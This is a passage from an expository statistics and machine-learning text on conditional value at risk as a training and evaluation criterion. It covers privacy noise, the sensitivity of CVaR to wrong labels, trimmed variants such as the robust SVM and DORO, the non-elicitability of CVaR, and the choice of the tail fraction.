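The first term is the usual sampling error and the second is the error added by privacy. With 10,000 cases, $\alpha=0.01$ and $B=1$, the privacy noise has an average size of 0.01 at $\varepsilon=1$ and 0.1 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. For a classifier with an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the sampling error of the CVaR is about 0.07, so privacy adds little error at $\varepsilon=1$ but is the larger source of error at $\varepsilon=0.1$. When the task is to choose among $M$ models, the privacy term becomes $\log(2M)/(\varepsilon n\alpha)$, and this rate is also tight.

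No private algorithm can avoid this problem. Suppose ten of the 10,000 people have a loss of 1 and everyone else has a loss of zero. The CVaR is 0.1, compared with zero if nobody had a loss. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, a private algorithm must give each output the same probability in both cases to within a factor of $e^{10\times0.1}$, or 2.7, so it cannot reliably distinguish them. The VaR is zero in both cases, so the difficulty is in averaging the tail, not locating it. People in the tail are often unusual, and their records may be the most sensitive.

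### One wrong label

The word "robust" has two meanings in this literature. A coherent measure makes a classifier robust to a change in the population by giving the largest losses more weight. In statistics, a method is robust if its result changes little when a few data points are wrong. The two aims conflict because wrong labels tend to produce large losses.

In this version of the earlier example, the losses of classifiers A and B are hinge losses, and an annotator has mislabeled one of the ten cases. A had placed this case far on the correct side, with $yf(x)=3$, so the wrong label raises its loss from 0 to 4. B's loss on the case rises from 0.55 to 1.45. The table includes a repaired version of A with its two largest losses reduced to 0.4. With the true labels, the repaired A has a lower loss than B on every case.

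| | Mean, true labels | Mean, one wrong label | CVaR at 0.2, true labels | CVaR at 0.2, one wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 2.10 | 3.50 |
| A, repaired | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

ERM still ranks the repaired A above B, but CVaR now ranks B above A, only because B was less confident in the right answer on the mislabelled case. The problem is worse at $\alpha=0.1$, where the mislabelled case alone determines the CVaR of all three classifiers, so repairing A leaves its score unchanged at 4.

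An incorrect label can raise CVaR by up to $1/\alpha$ times as much as it raises the mean. Lee and colleagues describe such effects with the influence function, the rate at which a measure changes when one adds a tiny share of cases with a given loss. The mean's influence function equals the added loss minus the current mean, so it has no upper limit. CVaR's influence function has no upper limit either, and when the added loss is above the VaR, it rises with that loss $1/\alpha$ times as fast as the mean's.

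### Discarding the largest losses

An opposite tradition in machine learning is to train on the easy cases and ignore the hard ones. Lee and colleagues cite a method for noisy labels that trains two networks side by side, each on low-loss cases chosen by the other. In effect, such a method minimises the average of the smallest losses. They call this average an inverted CVaR and show that an outlier has bounded influence on it. The measure is not coherent because it gives larger losses less weight.

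Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, discard only the most extreme cases and keep the focus on the rest of the tail. Their machine sorts the cases by how far their scores are on the wrong side, drops the worst fraction μ, and averages the scores from there to the fraction ν. Apart from the penalty on the weight vector, the objective is a difference of two CVaRs:

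$$\nu\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\nu(e)-\mu\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\mu(e),$$

where $e$ is the list of signed scores, as in the ν-machine. They measure robustness by the breakdown point, the largest share of contaminated cases at which the classifier still reflects the clean ones. Convex losses do badly by this standard. They grow without limit on the wrong side of the plane, so one case that lies far enough away can dominate training. Kanamori and colleagues prove that their machine's breakdown point is exactly μ, provided that ν and μ satisfy some simple inequalities, and strictly lower otherwise. This also saves work in tuning, since the user can skip settings that violate the inequalities.

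The same rule corrects the ranking in the example. With the wrong label in the data, dropping the largest of the ten losses and averaging the next two gives 2.1 for A, 0.4 for the repaired A and 0.55 for B, which are the CVaRs under the true labels. But if every label is right, the rule drops A's genuine loss of 3.0 and gives A a risk of 0.8 instead of 2.1.

Giving the largest losses no weight also makes the training problem non-convex. The machine's algorithm alternates between marking the fraction μ of samples with the largest losses as outliers and solving a convex problem. It stops after finitely many rounds, but its solution may not be the best one.

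Runtian Zhai and co-authors applied the idea to DRO in 2021 with a method called DORO. It assumes that a share ε of the training data are outliers and minimises the worst-case loss that remains after removing whichever data, up to that share, lowers it most. In practice, each training step drops the cases with the largest losses in the batch and applies CVaR or another DRO objective to the rest. Zhai and co-authors reported that DORO gave better and more stable results for the worst-off groups than ordinary DRO.

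Neither method can distinguish a wrong label from a rare patient by the size of the loss, because either can produce a loss of 3.0. Choosing μ or ε means judging how much of the tail is error, and if the guess is too high, the method leaves out the people the designer wanted to protect. Checking labels by hand is often a better use of effort. With 10,000 cases and $\alpha=0.01$, an expert has to review only the 100 or so with the highest losses, although this list changes as the model changes.

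### No single score to average

Two models can be compared by mean loss by averaging a score over the validation cases, but no score makes this work for CVaR. Suppose there are two hospitals of the same size. A model has a loss of 2 on every patient in the first, and in the second a loss of 4 on a quarter of the patients and 0 on the rest. A rival has a loss of 2.2 on every patient in both. If CVaR is the mean of the worst half of the losses, the model has a CVaR of 2 in each hospital, which is better than the rival's 2.2. When the hospitals are pooled, the model's CVaR rises to 2.5 while the rival's stays at 2.2, so the ranking reverses. An average score cannot produce this reversal, because a model with the better average in each hospital also has the better average overall.

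| CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$ | First hospital | Second hospital | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Rival | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

By CVaR, the model is better in each hospital but worse in the pooled data, as in the example of the doctor and the two wards. If the model had the better average score in each hospital, it would also have the better average score overall, so averaging a function of each patient's loss cannot reproduce the ranking by CVaR.

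Tilmann Gneiting pointed out in 2011 that CVaR is not elicitable, and the same example shows this. A summary of a distribution is elicitable if some scoring rule has its lowest average when the forecaster reports the summary's true value. For the mean, the squared error is such a rule. If a scoring rule for CVaR existed, a report of 2 would have the lowest average score in each hospital and therefore in the pooled data, but the correct report for the pooled data is 2.5. Johanna Ziegel showed in 2016 that the only elicitable law-invariant coherent measures are the expectiles, a family that includes the mean.

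Researchers can still estimate CVaR and compare the estimates. In 2016, Tobias Fissler and Ziegel proved that a scoring rule exists for VaR and CVaR reported together. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula is enough to rank models. For a fixed threshold $t$, the quantity $t+(\ell-t)_+/\alpha$ scores a single case, and its average can be compared across models if each has its own threshold.

One can find each model's VaR on half of the validation data and average the score on the other half. The result is an ordinary average with an ordinary standard error. It tends to be slightly too high because the threshold is not quite the best one. The usual estimate, which fits the threshold to the same cases, tends to be too low, as Lee and colleagues note, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of the bias. Errors in the threshold have little effect on the expected score. For the exponential losses,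 a threshold that cuts off 1.2 per cent of cases instead of 1 per cent raises it only from 5.61 to 5.62.

The number of validation cases is a harder limit. If a team sets aside 2,000 cases and evaluates at $\alpha=0.01$, the tail contains 20 of them, or 10 in each half. A team that compares dozens of models on so few cases will often select one that scored well by chance. To compare models on the worst 1 per cent of cases, it may have to set aside more validation data than it would to compare averages.

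### Choosing the tail fraction

Choosing α to minimize the CVaR always gives $\alpha=1$, where the CVaR is just the mean loss, because the CVaR falls as α rises. The designer therefore has to choose the α used for evaluation on other grounds, such as how much more common any kind of case might become after deployment.

The α used in training can differ from the one used in evaluation, and can be tuned by its effect on the evaluation measure. Training at 0.05 may give a lower CVaR at 0.01 than training at 0.01 does, because five times as many cases determine the fit and the maximum effect of a wrong label is a fifth as large. Tuning α by accuracy would defeat the purpose, since it tends to favour settings close to ERM.

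Sample size and label quality limit how small $\alpha$ can usefully be. With 1,000 cases, $\alpha=0.01$ leaves ten cases in the tail, too few for any of the guarantees above to mean much. If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, the worst 1 per cent of cases under a good model may be almost entirely mislabelled, and training would then teach the model to reproduce the wrong labels. With the same error rate and $\alpha=0.1$, mislabelled cases can make up at most a tenth of the tail.
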